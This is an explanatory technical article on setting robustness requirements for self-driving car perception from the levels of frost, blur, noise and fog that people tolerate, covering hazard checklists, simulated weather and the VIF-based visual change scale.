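# Setting requirements for machine vision from the visual conditions people can tolerate

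## What a requirement based on human vision says

Machine vision is software that works out which objects are in a camera image, where they are and where their edges run. In a self-driving car, the perception component does this, turning each image into outputs such as labels, boxes or outlines for the rest of the system to act on. Engineers who build a safety-critical part normally begin with requirements, which are statements of what the part must do, precise enough to check. Some requirements for perception can be based on human eyesight. People can recognise objects in fairly bad weather and poor light, and researchers can measure how much of either they tolerate. Under a requirement based on human vision, the component must tolerate at least as much.

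Frost can form on the windshield in front of a camera that a car uses to recognise other cars. A driver can still see the car ahead through a thin film of frost, but not through thick frost. The requirement has to specify the heaviest frost at which people recognise cars as well as they do through clear glass, in a form that a test engineer can use. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) does this for artificial frost on photographs. Under its requirement, recognition accuracy should not decrease as long as the visual change is 0.84 or less, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how much visual information the frost has removed.

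### A task that nobody has written down

Engineers do not know how to specify that there is a car in an image, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), so they cannot simply require a component to report every car. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) also lists what an instruction to detect a pedestrian in the road leaves open: what makes something a pedestrian, from what distance and how far hidden the component must detect one, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate.

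So engineers train the component instead. They collect images, people mark the cars in them, and an algorithm adjusts a neural network until its outputs match the marks. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) explains why the training images cannot serve as the specification. A specification covers a whole class of cases, possibly an infinite one, whereas a training set is a finite sample that may not represent what the car will meet, and dangerous cases tend to be rare. If no training image shows a frosted windshield, the set does not specify what the component should do behind one.

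ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, recommends methods for verifying and testing software. Salay and Czarnecki also calculated what share of these an engineer can still apply, giving more weight to the strongly recommended ones. Without a specification, about half remain usable (0.50 for verification, 0.52 for testing), even if people can read the inner workings of the software. With a specification but an unreadable component, which is the usual situation with a neural network, the share is 0.26 for verification and 0.97 for testing. A written specification therefore makes nearly all the testing methods usable, but this figure assumes the specification is complete, and a requirement about frost would be only a small part of one.

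In industry, requirements documents can still stop matching what the system does because teams retrain the model faster than they update the text. Saeeda and Abraham describe this problem in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026), based on interviews with 13 practitioners and 3 researchers in 2025. One advantage of a requirement based on human vision is that it concerns only images and outputs, so it applies unchanged to a retrained network.

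### Small pixel changes and real weather

Engineers can work around the missing specification by requiring only robustness, which means, roughly, that a component keeps working when its input changes. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) points out that robustness to changed inputs has a natural mathematical form, although the perception task as a whole does not. For example, an engineer can require a component to recognise through light frost whatever it recognises through clear glass, without having to define what a car is.

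Beyond that rough sense there is no agreed definition, as Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, found when they surveyed the field. The version that formal verification usually works with is local robustness, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) states it in the standard way. Let f(x) be the label that the component gives to image x. The component is robust at x if

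f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a distance between two images, calculated from their pixel values, and ε is a small number. With the most common distance, the condition covers every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. Researchers adopted this condition because of adversarial examples, which are images altered almost imperceptibly to make a network mislabel them.

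Frost does not fit this definition, even with a larger ε. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, halving the brightness of a scene changes a white pixel by 0.5. A person still recognises everything in the scene, but ε would have to be 0.5 to cover the change. Replacing any image with a uniform mid-grey rectangle also changes each pixel by at most 0.5, even though it erases the whole picture. The component would therefore have to give the grey rectangle the same label as a photograph of a car and the same label as a photograph of an empty road, which no useful component can do.

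Testing only at small ε leaves out the conditions that matter on the road. Hu and colleagues illustrate this in the 2022 paper with eight altered photographs in which people easily recognise a car. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, failed on three of them, one with changed contrast, one with defocus blur and one with added noise. The photographs were chosen as illustrations, so they don't give a failure rate. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) compared driving conditions in simulation and on real roads, and found that the dim light of fog and low sun reduced the performance of perception models most.

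Engineers write requirements about such conditions in terms of a transformation, which is a function with adjustable parameters that alters an image to imitate a change in the scene or the camera. A transformation for frost might blend a pattern of ice crystals into the photograph, with one parameter for how strongly the pattern shows. The test then covers only images that frost could plausibly produce, and the change to the image can be large.

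### Outputs that stay and outputs that move

Changing an image may or may not change the correct output. An output is invariant under a transformation if it stays the same, and equivariant if it changes along with the input. In an example from *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (2023), if an object shifts 5 pixels to the right, the box a detector draws around it should do the same. The position of the box is equivariant, while its size and label are invariant. Frost doesn't move objects in the image, so every output should be invariant under frost.

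Real detectors meet these conditions less well than one would expect. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) placed each test image on a black background in four positions, at most one pixel apart in each direction, and ran three common detectors on all four. They then scored each detector twice, once using the most favourable position for every image and once using the least favourable. The two scores for average precision, which measures out of 100 how well a detector finds objects and places boxes, differed by 5.1 to 8.1 points. In one image, the same animal was labelled an elephant or a cow depending on the position. Comparing extremes exaggerates what a user would notice, and the ordinary score lay about midway between them. Still, a one-pixel shift would not change any person's answer. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports the same fault in classifiers,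 even those trained on billions of images.

### The 2020 position paper

Hu, Salay and colleagues first proposed taking the limits from human vision in a 2020 workshop paper, *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*. They argue that a component should withstand any change to the image that would not alter what a person perceives. Each requirement has three parts: a formally defined transformation, a range of values for its parameters, and a statement of whether each output must be invariant or equivariant over that range. For the frost camera, these are a frost function, a range of frost strengths from none up to some limit, and a statement that labels and boxes must not change. Hu and colleagues also require the set of detections to stay the same, so no car may vanish or appear.

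Engineers derive such a requirement in three steps. They first use research on the human visual system to identify which kinds of change leave recognition intact, and then express each kind as a transformation. Finally, they search the transformation's parameter values for the point where people would begin to be affected. This search requires a way to decide, for each image, whether that point has been reached. Hu and colleagues proposed using image quality metrics, formulas that compare an altered image with its original and predict how a viewer would perceive the difference. Hu and colleagues ran no experiment with people at this stage.

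The paper divides the changes that should not affect a model's output into those that people cannot see and those that they see but tolerate. Each kind needs a different argument. If people cannot tell two images apart, there is no reason for the outputs to differ. A visible change such as frost needs its own evidence that people still recognise what is behind it, up to a specific amount. Nearly all the work in setting a requirement concerns visible changes, which include nearly all bad weather.

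A requirement can have almost the same form without referring to human vision. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) write a performance requirement, such as finding pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away, and attach a list of camera conditions under which it must hold. Experts divide each condition into grades, drawing on data and the description of where the vehicle will operate. A lens scratch, for instance, may count as "low" if AI perception can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs detection. This approach covers faults that the 2020 paper does not discuss, such as an unstable power supply. But a limit defined by what the software tolerates cannot be used to judge that software. The main reason to measure human recognition is that it gives a reference point outside the software.

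### What the YOLOv4 demonstration can show

Hu and colleagues tried their procedure on YOLOv4, then a leading object detector, using a single street scene from the Berkeley DeepDrive collection. The transformation was Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel. These amounts average zero, and the variance measures how widely they spread. They tested increasing variances, using a formula called the visual signal-to-noise ratio to check whether the noise was visible in each image. By that formula, the noise remained invisible at variances from 0 to 0.067.

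They then ran YOLOv4 with noise of variance 0.001, near the bottom of the range, and two outputs changed. It now labelled a sign beside the traffic lights as a traffic light, and it detected a car below the sign that it had missed in the original image.

The amount of noise depends on the scale of the pixel values, which the paper does not give. A variance of 0.067 means a standard deviation of about 0.26. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the noise typically shifts a pixel by about a quarter of the range from black to white, which produces coarse, plainly visible grain. If they run from 0 to 255, the shift is about a quarter of one grey level, which is invisible. But on that scale the noise in the test had a standard deviation of only about 0.03 grey levels. Rounding pixels to whole numbers would remove it, so it could have changed the detector's output only if the detector received unrounded values.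 The 0-to-1 scale fits the test better, because the test's variance of 0.001 then produces a faint grain of about 8 grey levels in 255. On that scale, however, the upper limit of 0.067 is almost certainly too high for the noise to be invisible.

The demonstration shows that a requirement of this form can be tested. A machine can produce the altered images and compare the outputs, and if the requirement allows no exceptions, one counterexample shows that the system fails it. Passing any number of these tests does not prove that the system meets the requirement, as Hu and colleagues note. Proof would take formal verification.

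They also conclude that this version of YOLO would be unsafe in automated driving, but one image cannot support that. It gives no failure rate, and it doesn't show that noise is a particular weakness, since Manfredi and Wang saw labels and boxes change in other detectors after a shift of one pixel. The second of the two changes was an improvement for any driver, because the detector found a car it had missed before. It counts as a violation only because the 2020 paper required the same detections as before, whether or not they were correct. That paper did not explicitly distinguish between requiring unchanged detections and requiring correct ones. The 2022 paper sets a separate requirement for each.

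The later paper also replaces the formula's verdict on what people tolerate with answers from about 2,000 participants. With that change, the whole task runs as follows:

1. Choose the conditions that the component must cope with, such as frost, and a transformation to imitate each.
2. Choose a scale for the amount of change.
3. Run an experiment to measure how well people recognise the objects at each amount.
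4. Estimate the limit up to which their recognition does not measurably worsen.
5. Write the requirement formally, with that limit in it.
6. Test the component on images within the limit.
7. Judge whether human tolerance is the right bar for the system in question.

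## Choosing which conditions to specify

A requirement covers only the conditions its writers thought to include, and they cannot include every possible image. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues calculated in *CV-HAZOP* that there are about 10^739,811 possible greyscale images of just 640 by 480 pixels. Engineers therefore choose kinds of condition, such as frost or low sun, and test examples of each. They can start from a description of where the vehicle will drive, or from a checklist of what can go wrong between the light source and the software.

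### Starting from where the vehicle will drive

An operational design domain is the range of roads, light, weather and traffic in which a system should work. *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) sets out how to specify one, mainly for vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions. It divides the domain into scenery (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions, and dynamic elements (mostly other traffic). The environmental conditions are weather (air temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall), particulates, illumination and connectivity.

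Every attribute needs an objective measurement. If a system can handle only light rain, its domain must specify a limit, such as rainfall below 2.5 mm per hour. An entry for "rainfall" alone would cover even heavy downpours, because a general attribute includes all its subdivisions. Limits can also depend on each other. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry conditions but only 40 km/h in rain. The vehicle must also detect when it is about to leave its domain, so that it can hand control to a person or bring itself to a safe state.

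This produces a list of conditions, but an engineer cannot yet use it to test a perception component. A rainfall rate in millimetres per hour doesn't specify how the rain changes the image, and the same shower looks different at night or through a wet lens. ISO 34503 does not cover test procedures, so somebody still has to work out how rain at 2.5 mm per hour affects an image. The environmental conditions also describe the vehicle's surroundings, so they don't include a badly focused lens or an over-compressed image.

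### How engineers write perception requirements

Car engineers use operational design domains, often to organise their data. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed 19 people from five companies in seven sessions between December 2021 and April 2022, and these domains came up in every session. Teams can sort camera images by the conditions in the domain to see which conditions lack data. One participant described collecting more images for conditions in which the model performed badly, such as night or snow.

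Within a domain, teams work with scenarios, which are specific driving situations. Some teams start with a rough set of requirements and refine them by watching what happens in tests. One participant thought it would be impossible to capture an autonomous vehicle's behaviour in the classical way, by writing requirements and breaking them down into smaller ones.

Participants also found it hard to set numerical requirements for perception. A top-level goal might be to hit an object no more than once in a billion hours, but it is difficult to derive from this how accurate the perception component must be, and harder still how precisely people must mark the training images. One participant asked whether a recognition rate of 99% would be good enough. Another, who sets measurable requirements for image sharpness, said that their effect on a machine learning algorithm's performance is "not at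 all linear". One participant said that each car has to do better than a human driver in unforeseen situations, but did not expect neural networks to manage it. Measuring human limits would at least put a number on part of that requirement.

The chosen conditions also go out of date. The engineers and researchers whom Saeeda and Abraham interviewed described rapid changes in cameras and other sensors. A new camera can change the resolution, range or field of view on which the requirements were based, and the test documents do not always reflect these changes. An engineering manager said that Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, once set the only tests to meet, but that individual countries now have their own variants. Both studies recruited mainly in the Swedish car industry, so practice elsewhere may differ.

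### A checklist of visual hazards

CV-HAZOP is a checklist of hazards for computer vision. It applies hazard and operability analysis, an established safety engineering method in which experts ask how each part of a system could deviate from what its designers intended.

Zendel and colleagues describe vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, strikes objects and reaches the camera, which they call the observer. An algorithm then processes the image. A hazard is anything that causes information to be lost in this flow. For the analysis, they split the observer into optics and electronics and added a separate location for relations between several objects, giving seven locations in total.

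Each location has parameters, such as the transparency of the medium or the focusing of the camera. The experts combined every parameter with guide words, which are short prompts for imagining a deviation. "Less" applied to the medium suggests air that is thinner than expected. "As well as" suggests a second lamp shining on the same object, and "part of" suggests an object partly hidden by another. The 52 parameters and 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. Some made no sense and others had several meanings. At least three authors worked on each location, and after a year the experts had 947 meaningful entries.

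Some evidence suggests that the listed hazards are difficult for software. Zendel and colleagues tested six algorithms for stereo vision, which estimates distance from two camera views, and found that they performed clearly worse at these hazards than on average. But stereo vision is a different task from recognising a car, so the result may not hold for every hazard on the list.

The checklist is deliberately general, so its users first have to state the task and the conditions in which the algorithm should work, then discard entries that don't apply. An operational design domain can supply those conditions. A team whose vehicle never drives in snow can drop the entries about snow, but it can also find camera faults in the checklist that it would not have identified from the domain.

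### From 1,470 entries to eight transformations

Hu and colleagues used CV-HAZOP in their 2022 paper to decide which image transformations to study. They started from 1,470 entries, far more than Zendel and colleagues counted, probably because their annotated copy, *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, often spreads one meaning over several numbered rows, each with a different consequence. They shortened the checklist, then compared it with 50 transformations from Albumentations, a library of image functions, and ImageNet-C, a benchmark of artificially damaged photographs.

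| What they cut | Before | After | What they removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist entries | 1,470 | 954 | Entries about the algorithm, the number of observers, or time |
| Transformations | 50 | 45 | Transformations with no link to a hazard |
| Transformations | 45 | 31 | Transformations without a continuous range of strengths |
| Transformations | 31 | 8 | All but one transformation for each checklist entry |

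Entries about the algorithm describe changes to the software, not the image, so removing them loses nothing here. Entries about time or several observers describe real hazards, but a change to a single image can't represent them. Each transformation needs a continuous range because the later steps involve finding a limit along it. Mirroring a photograph, for example, can only be on or off. The last cut avoids studying the same hazard twice, and each additional transformation would have needed its own measurements with people.

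The eight that remain are contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter (random shifts in colour), JPEG compression, Gaussian noise, and changes to the red, green and blue values. Only frost directly imitates weather. ImageNet-C also contains artificial fog and snow, but neither is among the eight.

To link a transformation to the checklist, an engineer identifies where in the vision process the change happens, which property it affects, and how. For defocus blur, the location is the observer, the property is focusing, and the guide word is "less". These lead to entry 1018, where the depth of field, the range of distances that the lens shows sharply, is smaller than expected. The entry lists smoothed edges as the consequence. Neighbouring rows with the same meaning add that contrast falls and that an algorithm may treat a blurred area as empty. On a road, that area could contain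 a car, so defocus blur is safety-related. Its strength can also increase gradually, so it meets the next criterion too.

A real lens blurs objects according to their distance, and the checklist notes that this is true even when nothing is in focus. The usual software function only approximates this effect, because it blurs the whole photograph equally, including a car that a real lens would have kept sharp.

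Engineers can also start from a written description of a hazard. A poster by Hu and colleagues describes an automatic method that first extracts the change from the description, so that "frost on the windshield" becomes "frost". It then looks for an image transformation whose description matches, in this case one that adds artificial frost.

### What the cuts leave out

The requirement concerns single images, so it cannot cover anything that changes over time. For instance, if a lamp flickers out of step with the camera's exposure, one frame may be bright and the next dark. A component could handle each brightness level well and still lose track of a car as its outputs change from frame to frame. The requirement also can't cover differences between cameras, such as when one has frosted over and another is clear.

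Other hazards, such as unusual clothing, could appear in a single photograph, but no transformation in the two collections can produce them. In a short account of the method, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger mention that an object's texture is one of the checklist's parameters, but adjusting colour, blur or noise cannot put a pedestrian in a carnival costume. Finding such images is also hard. A participant in the study by Habibullah and colleagues asked how anyone could define whether a dataset covers enough variety of children as well as enough children. Occlusion and changes of viewpoint need still other methods.

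There are eight transformations for 954 entries, or less than 1%, but this figure understates the coverage because many entries only refer to others or repeat them with a different consequence. The eight tests don't measure how a component performs in rain, so an engineer whose domain includes rain must add a transformation for it.

### Ways to imitate weather

Simulated weather has to affect both people and software as real weather does, because both the experiment that sets the limit and the test of the component rely on it. If artificial frost is easier to see through than real frost, the limit will be too generous. If it causes software errors that real frost does not, a good component may fail the test.

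The simplest method is to blend a texture into the photograph, as ImageNet-C does with randomly chosen images of frost. This is quick and works on any photograph, but the strength of the blend has no physical unit, so an engineer cannot compare it with a measurement of frost on a real windshield.

Fog permits a more physical approach, because it hides distant objects more than near ones. The standard model, Koschmieder's law, calculates each pixel of the foggy image I from the clear image J:

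I = J · t + A · (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd).

Here d is the distance to whatever the pixel shows, β is the density of the fog, A is the colour of the light that the fog scatters towards the camera, and t is the share of the object's own light that gets through. Under a common convention, visibility is the distance at which t falls to 5%, which makes β about 3 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 150 metres, 37% of the light from a car 50 metres away reaches the camera, but only about 14% from a car at 100 metres. An engineer can therefore calculate β directly from the visibility in metres specified in an operational design domain.

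The model still needs a distance for every pixel, and errors in these distances leave unnaturally clear patches. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) estimate the distances with a neural network and use more than 2,000 real foggy images to help choose the fog's colour. Earlier methods often gave fog a blue or green tint.

Generative image models learn from examples to turn clear photographs into foggy ones. Mohamed and Huang left them out of their comparison because they generally do not offer the same explicit control over visibility. That is a serious drawback when a requirement sets a numerical limit, because the tester has to know how much fog each image contains.

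A simulator avoids the problem of distance because it builds the whole scene and can show it in any weather. If two scenes differ only in weather, any drop in performance can be attributed to the weather. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) uses synthetic pairs like this to test drone detectors. Snow lowered average precision by 8.1 points and raised the share of drones missed by 15.8 points. For fog, the changes were 6.2 and 12.7 points. False alarms hardly changed, so the weather mainly caused the detectors to miss drones. However, everything in a simulated scene is artificial. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) lists differences in object appearance, sensors, backgrounds and scene composition among the reasons detectors trained on synthetic images often do much worse on real ones. Adding weather to a real photograph keeps most of these things real.

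Recordings of real weather avoid the need to simulate it, but there are few of them. The Foggy Driving test set has 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). Fog is hard to predict, and it keeps people at home, so the recordings show fewer vehicles and pedestrians. A real foggy photograph also has no clear version taken at the same moment, so it is hard to calculate how much the fog changed the image.

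### Comparing artificial and real weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested whether models that perform well in artificial conditions also perform well in real ones. They used segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, all trained on clear street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. They ran each model on Cityscapes images with each of 15 artificial changes, at the middle of five strengths, and on real images of similar scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They calculated the correlation between the models' scores on the artificial and real conditions, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none.

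| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The benchmark's fog is a haze pattern that does not vary with distance, so its weak result does not count against Koschmieder's law. The result for night is unsurprising because the benchmark's brightness change makes images lighter. Snow had the highest correlation, even though the artificial snow looks different from real snow to a person.

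Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial changes are a reliable proxy for real ones overall, but this holds only for comparing models with each other. If every model lost 5 points of accuracy in artificial snow and 30 in real snow, the two sets of scores could still correlate perfectly. A requirement that accuracy must not fall depends on the size of the loss, so a model could pass with artificial snow and fail badly in real snow.

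Mohamed and Huang tested artificial fog images less directly, by using them to train object detectors. They trained detectors on clear images or on the same kind of images with physics-based artificial fog, then tested them on 1,140 photographs of real fog. Average precision was 6.5 out of 100 for detectors trained on clear images, 6.3 for those trained on fog of a single density, and 5.9 for those trained on mixed densities. Training on artificial fog had improved detection in artificial fog but not in real fog. The real photographs also came from a different part of the world, which may partly explain why all the scores are so low.

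They also asked 22 people to compare their fog with that of an earlier method on 20 scenes, with the visibility matched. People chose the new fog as more realistic in 93% of the 440 comparisons. But when Mohamed and Huang trained detectors on each kind of fog and then on real fog, the detectors scored 27.2 with the new method and 27.9 with the old, a difference within the variation between training runs. The detector test used the same distance estimates for both methods, so it compared only part of what people had judged. Still, the fact that artificial fog looks realistic to people is not evidence that software will respond to it as it does to real fog.

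Neither study measured whether people recognise objects equally well in artificial and real weather, and a limit based on human vision also depends on that. An engineer who sets a limit with artificial fog should therefore test both people and the component on real foggy photographs, even if only a hundred or so are available.

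## Choosing a scale for the amount of change

A limit on frost or blur needs a scale. The same value of a transformation's parameter can affect two photographs very differently, so Hu and colleagues set their 2022 limits on a scale of visual change, Δv, rather than on the parameter. An engineer calculates Δv from each altered image and its original.

### Problems with parameter values

Suppose a transformation doubles every pixel value, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. In a dark photograph, a car at 0.10 on a road at 0.05 stands out more, because the values become 0.20 and 0.10. In a snowy scene, a white car at 0.9 against snow at 0.7 disappears, because both values reach the maximum of 1. A requirement that covered every image up to twice as bright would include the car that nobody can see and leave out a night scene that people see better at three times the brightness.

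Some transformations have several parameters, and the effect of one can depend on the values of the others. A limit expressed in parameter values would then need a boundary for every combination.

Fixed parameter values also cover the range of visual change unevenly. The ImageNet-C benchmark uses five strengths of each transformation. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calculated Δv for the benchmark's images and divided the scale into 40 equal steps, counting a step as covered if it contained at least 20 images. The five strengths of frost covered 44% of the scale, and those of motion blur covered 33%. For Gaussian noise, the benchmark had almost no images with a Δv below 0.5.

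Parameter values drawn at random covered the whole scale for frost and 97% of it for motion blur, but still only 59% for shot noise, which imitates the grain of a photograph taken in poor light. The amount of shot noise rises exponentially with its parameter, so random values rarely produce a faint grain. An engineer can use the parameter to generate altered images, but should then calculate Δv for each one and sort the images by that value.

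### Problems with average pixel error

The simplest way to compare an altered image with its original is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. Sheikh and Bovik (2006), in *Image Information and Visual Quality*, show why this is a poor guide to what people see. They altered one photograph in three ways, adjusting each to give about the same mean squared error. The version with stretched contrast looked better than the original, while the blurred and heavily compressed versions looked clearly worse.

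Sheikh and Bovik also asked people to rate 779 altered images, made from 29 photographs with five kinds of distortion. About 20 to 25 people rated each image. A standard pixel-based score, calculated from mean squared error, had a correlation of 0.83 with the ratings, compared with 0.95 for visual information fidelity (VIF), the score they were proposing. For white noise, the typical error on a 100-point scale was 2.6 points for the pixel-based score and 2.5 for VIF. For blur, it was 9.8 points for the pixel-based score and 3.4 for VIF. So pixel error measures noise reasonably well but blur badly.

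Sheikh and Bovik chose one setting of VIF by trying different values, which slightly favours VIF in this comparison. However, VIF did better than the other scores at every setting they plotted.

### The definition of visual change

Hu and colleagues combine VIF with the visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR), the formula from their 2020 demonstration. For an original image x and an altered image x′:

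Δv(x, x′) = 0 if VSNR(x, x′) = ∞ or VIF(x, x′) > 1

Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise.

The first condition covers changes that people can't see. *VSNR* (Chandler and Hemami, 2007) describes a two-stage calculation. The first stage estimates how strong a distortion must be for people to notice it in a given image, since a busy texture can hide noise that would be obvious on a plain wall. If the distortion is below this threshold, the result is infinity and the calculation stops. The second stage measures how bad a visible distortion is, but Δv does not use that result. VSNR works with physical brightness and viewing angle, so an engineer must specify the screen and the viewing distance. Grain that is visible on a monitor from half a metre away may be invisible from across the room.

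The second condition covers changes that improve an image, such as a moderate increase in contrast. These changes raise VIF above 1, which would make Δv negative without this condition. Other scores also rise when processing makes an image look better than the original. The 2025 comparison *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* includes a version of the video quality score VMAF that was designed not to rise in this case.

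As a result, an improved image can look quite different from the original and still have a Δv of 0. A requirement that covers every Δv up to 0.84 therefore also covers improved images. This seems reasonable, because a component should not stop detecting a car when the car becomes easier to see.

Shen and colleagues later dropped VSNR and defined Δv as 1 − VIF, or 0 if that is negative. An invisible change can then score slightly above 0, which should make little difference to a limit as high as 0.84. In their example of frost on a photograph, a barely visible trace scores 0.005, and two heavier layers score 0.71 and 0.96.

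### How VIF measures lost information

VIF is the share of the information in the original image that a viewer could still extract from the altered one. Sheikh and Bovik treat sight as a noisy channel, like a poor telephone line. Even a perfect photograph loses something on its way to the brain, and a damaged photograph loses more. The calculation has five steps:

1. Split both images into frequency bands, each containing detail of one size and orientation. Fine texture and broad shapes end up in different bands.
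2. Estimate how much the detail in each part of the original varies. A clear sky varies little, while leaves and sharp edges vary a lot.
3. Compare the two images to estimate how much of the original detail remains in each place and how much unrelated noise the change has added.
4. Add the same amount of random noise to both images, to represent the imperfections of the eye and the nervous system.
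5. Calculate how much information about the original gets through in each case, add up the results for all the bands, and divide the total for the altered image by the total for the original.

As a formula, this is

VIF = Σⱼ I(Cⱼ; Fⱼ | sⱼ) / Σⱼ I(Cⱼ; Eⱼ | sⱼ).

Here j numbers the bands and C is the detail in the original. E is what reaches the brain from the original, and F is what reaches it from the altered image. I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one signal reveals about another, and s describes how the strength of the detail varies across the original. Within one band, the two quantities are

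I(C; E | s) = ½ Σᵢ Σₖ log₂(1 + sᵢ²λₖ / σₙ²)

I(C; F | s) = ½ Σᵢ Σₖ log₂(1 + gᵢ²sᵢ²λₖ / (σᵥ² + σₙ²)).

The index i runs over small blocks of the band and k over the components of each block. The product sᵢ²λₖ is the variance of the original detail, or roughly its strength. The factor gᵢ is the proportion of the contrast that survives, σᵥ² is the variance of the added noise, and σₙ² is the variance of the noise inside the viewer. Each fraction in the formula is a signal-to-noise ratio. Blur and fading reduce gᵢ, while grain increases σᵥ².

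Dividing by the information in the original adjusts the score for differences between photographs. In an example from Sheikh and Bovik, a viewer can extract 2.0 bits per pixel from an altered image. If the viewer could extract 2.1 bits per pixel from the original, nearly all the information has survived and the ratio is 0.95. If the viewer could extract 5.0, the ratio is 0.40.

### One frequency band worked by hand

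The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Take a single band in which the detail has a variance of 100 everywhere, and let the viewer's internal noise have a variance of 2. The formula then reduces to

VIF = log₂(1 + 100g² / (σᵥ² + 2)) / log₂(1 + 100 / 2).

The denominator is log₂(51), or 5.67. Halving the contrast sets g to 0.5 and reduces the variance of the detail from 100 to 25. The numerator becomes log₂(1 + 25/2), or 3.75, so VIF is about 0.66 and Δv about 0.34. If the change also adds noise with a variance of 10, the numerator falls to log₂(1 + 25/12), or 1.62, so VIF is about 0.29 and Δv about 0.71.

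| Change to the band | Mean squared error | VIF | Δv |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Contrast halved | 25 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Noise added | 10 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Contrast halved and noise added | 35 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Contrast doubled | 100 | 1.35 | 0 |

Mean squared error ranks these changes differently. It is highest for doubled contrast, even though doubling the contrast makes the detail easier to see. It is lower for added noise than for halved contrast, even though the noise removes more information.

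Δv depends on the variance of the internal noise, which nobody measures directly. Sheikh and Bovik found that VIF predicted people's ratings best when they set this variance to about 0.1, but that the exact value had little effect on accuracy. In the worked band, however, reducing the variance from 2 to 0.1 lowers Δv for halved contrast from 0.34 to 0.20 and raises it for halved contrast with noise from 0.71 to 0.82.

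The right setting also depends on the range of the pixel values, and versions of VIF can use different bands. Sheikh and Bovik used only the bands with the finest detail in their tests. A limit of 0.84 is therefore meaningful only for the version of VIF used to measure it. The requirement should specify that version and its settings, and the test engineer should use the same ones.

### Changes that VIF does not fit

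VIF is designed for changes that weaken an image's detail, add noise, or both. Frost roughly fits this description because blending in a texture fades the photograph and adds an unrelated pattern, although ice crystals are not random noise. Very heavy JPEG compression fits less well. Sheikh and Bovik found that their distortion model could no longer reproduce how annoying the result looked.

VIF doesn't work for geometric changes because it compares each part of the altered image with the same position in the original. If the camera moves and everything shifts sideways by a few pixels, fine detail no longer lines up and VIF counts it as lost, even though a person would see the same scene. Shen and colleagues therefore limit Δv to changes in pixel values and say that geometric changes need a different measure.

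Δv also leaves out colour, because Sheikh and Bovik calculated VIF from brightness alone. A change of hue at constant brightness would have a Δv of 0. This probably matters little for recognising cars, but for a component that reads traffic lights, an engineer would need a measure that includes colour.

### A score for the whole image

Δv is a single number for an entire photograph, so it can be low even when the important object is completely hidden. If a pedestrian accounts for 3% of the information in a street scene and a patch of ice completely covers only the pedestrian, VIF is 0.97 and Δv is 0.03. Δv can also be high when the important object is clear, because textured areas and strong edges contain far more information than smooth ones. For example, damage to the image of the trees behind a plain grey van could produce a high Δv while leaving the van perfectly clear.

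VIF can also be calculated for one region at a time, so an engineer could score only the area around each object. This would be a new scale, and the engineer would have to measure people's limits again on it. Regional scoring is less necessary for a transformation that affects the whole image evenly, such as a uniform blur.

Calculating Δv also requires the undamaged original image. A car on the road has only the frosted image, so it can't use Δv to check whether it has passed its limit. That check requires a quantity the car can measure while driving, such as light in lux or visibility in metres.

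### Quality and recognition

The people in Sheikh and Bovik's study rated how visible and annoying the distortions were, on a scale from "Bad" to "Excellent", but were not asked what the photographs showed. A picture can look terrible and still be easy to recognise. Hu and colleagues give an example of a photograph of a car under defocus blur with a Δv of 0.985. By this measure the blur has removed nearly all the visual information, yet people easily recognise the car. The same photograph with its brightness changed has a Δv of 0.507.

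The same Δv can therefore mean different things for different transformations. For people's accuracy on ordinary photographs, Hu and colleagues measured limits from 0.48 for colour jitter to 0.98 for defocus blur. Blur probably has a high limit because it destroys fine detail, which contains much of the information, but leaves the broad shape of a car. In the larger 2024 experiments by Shen and colleagues, people's accuracy also began to fall quickly at different points for different transformations.

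Results from Sheikh and Bovik support the same conclusion. A given VIF corresponded to similar ratings across distortions for images of good to medium quality, but the ratings differed more for poor images. Seven of the eight accuracy limits for ordinary photographs probably fall in this less consistent range, since they are at a Δv of 0.77 or more (a VIF of 0.23 or less).

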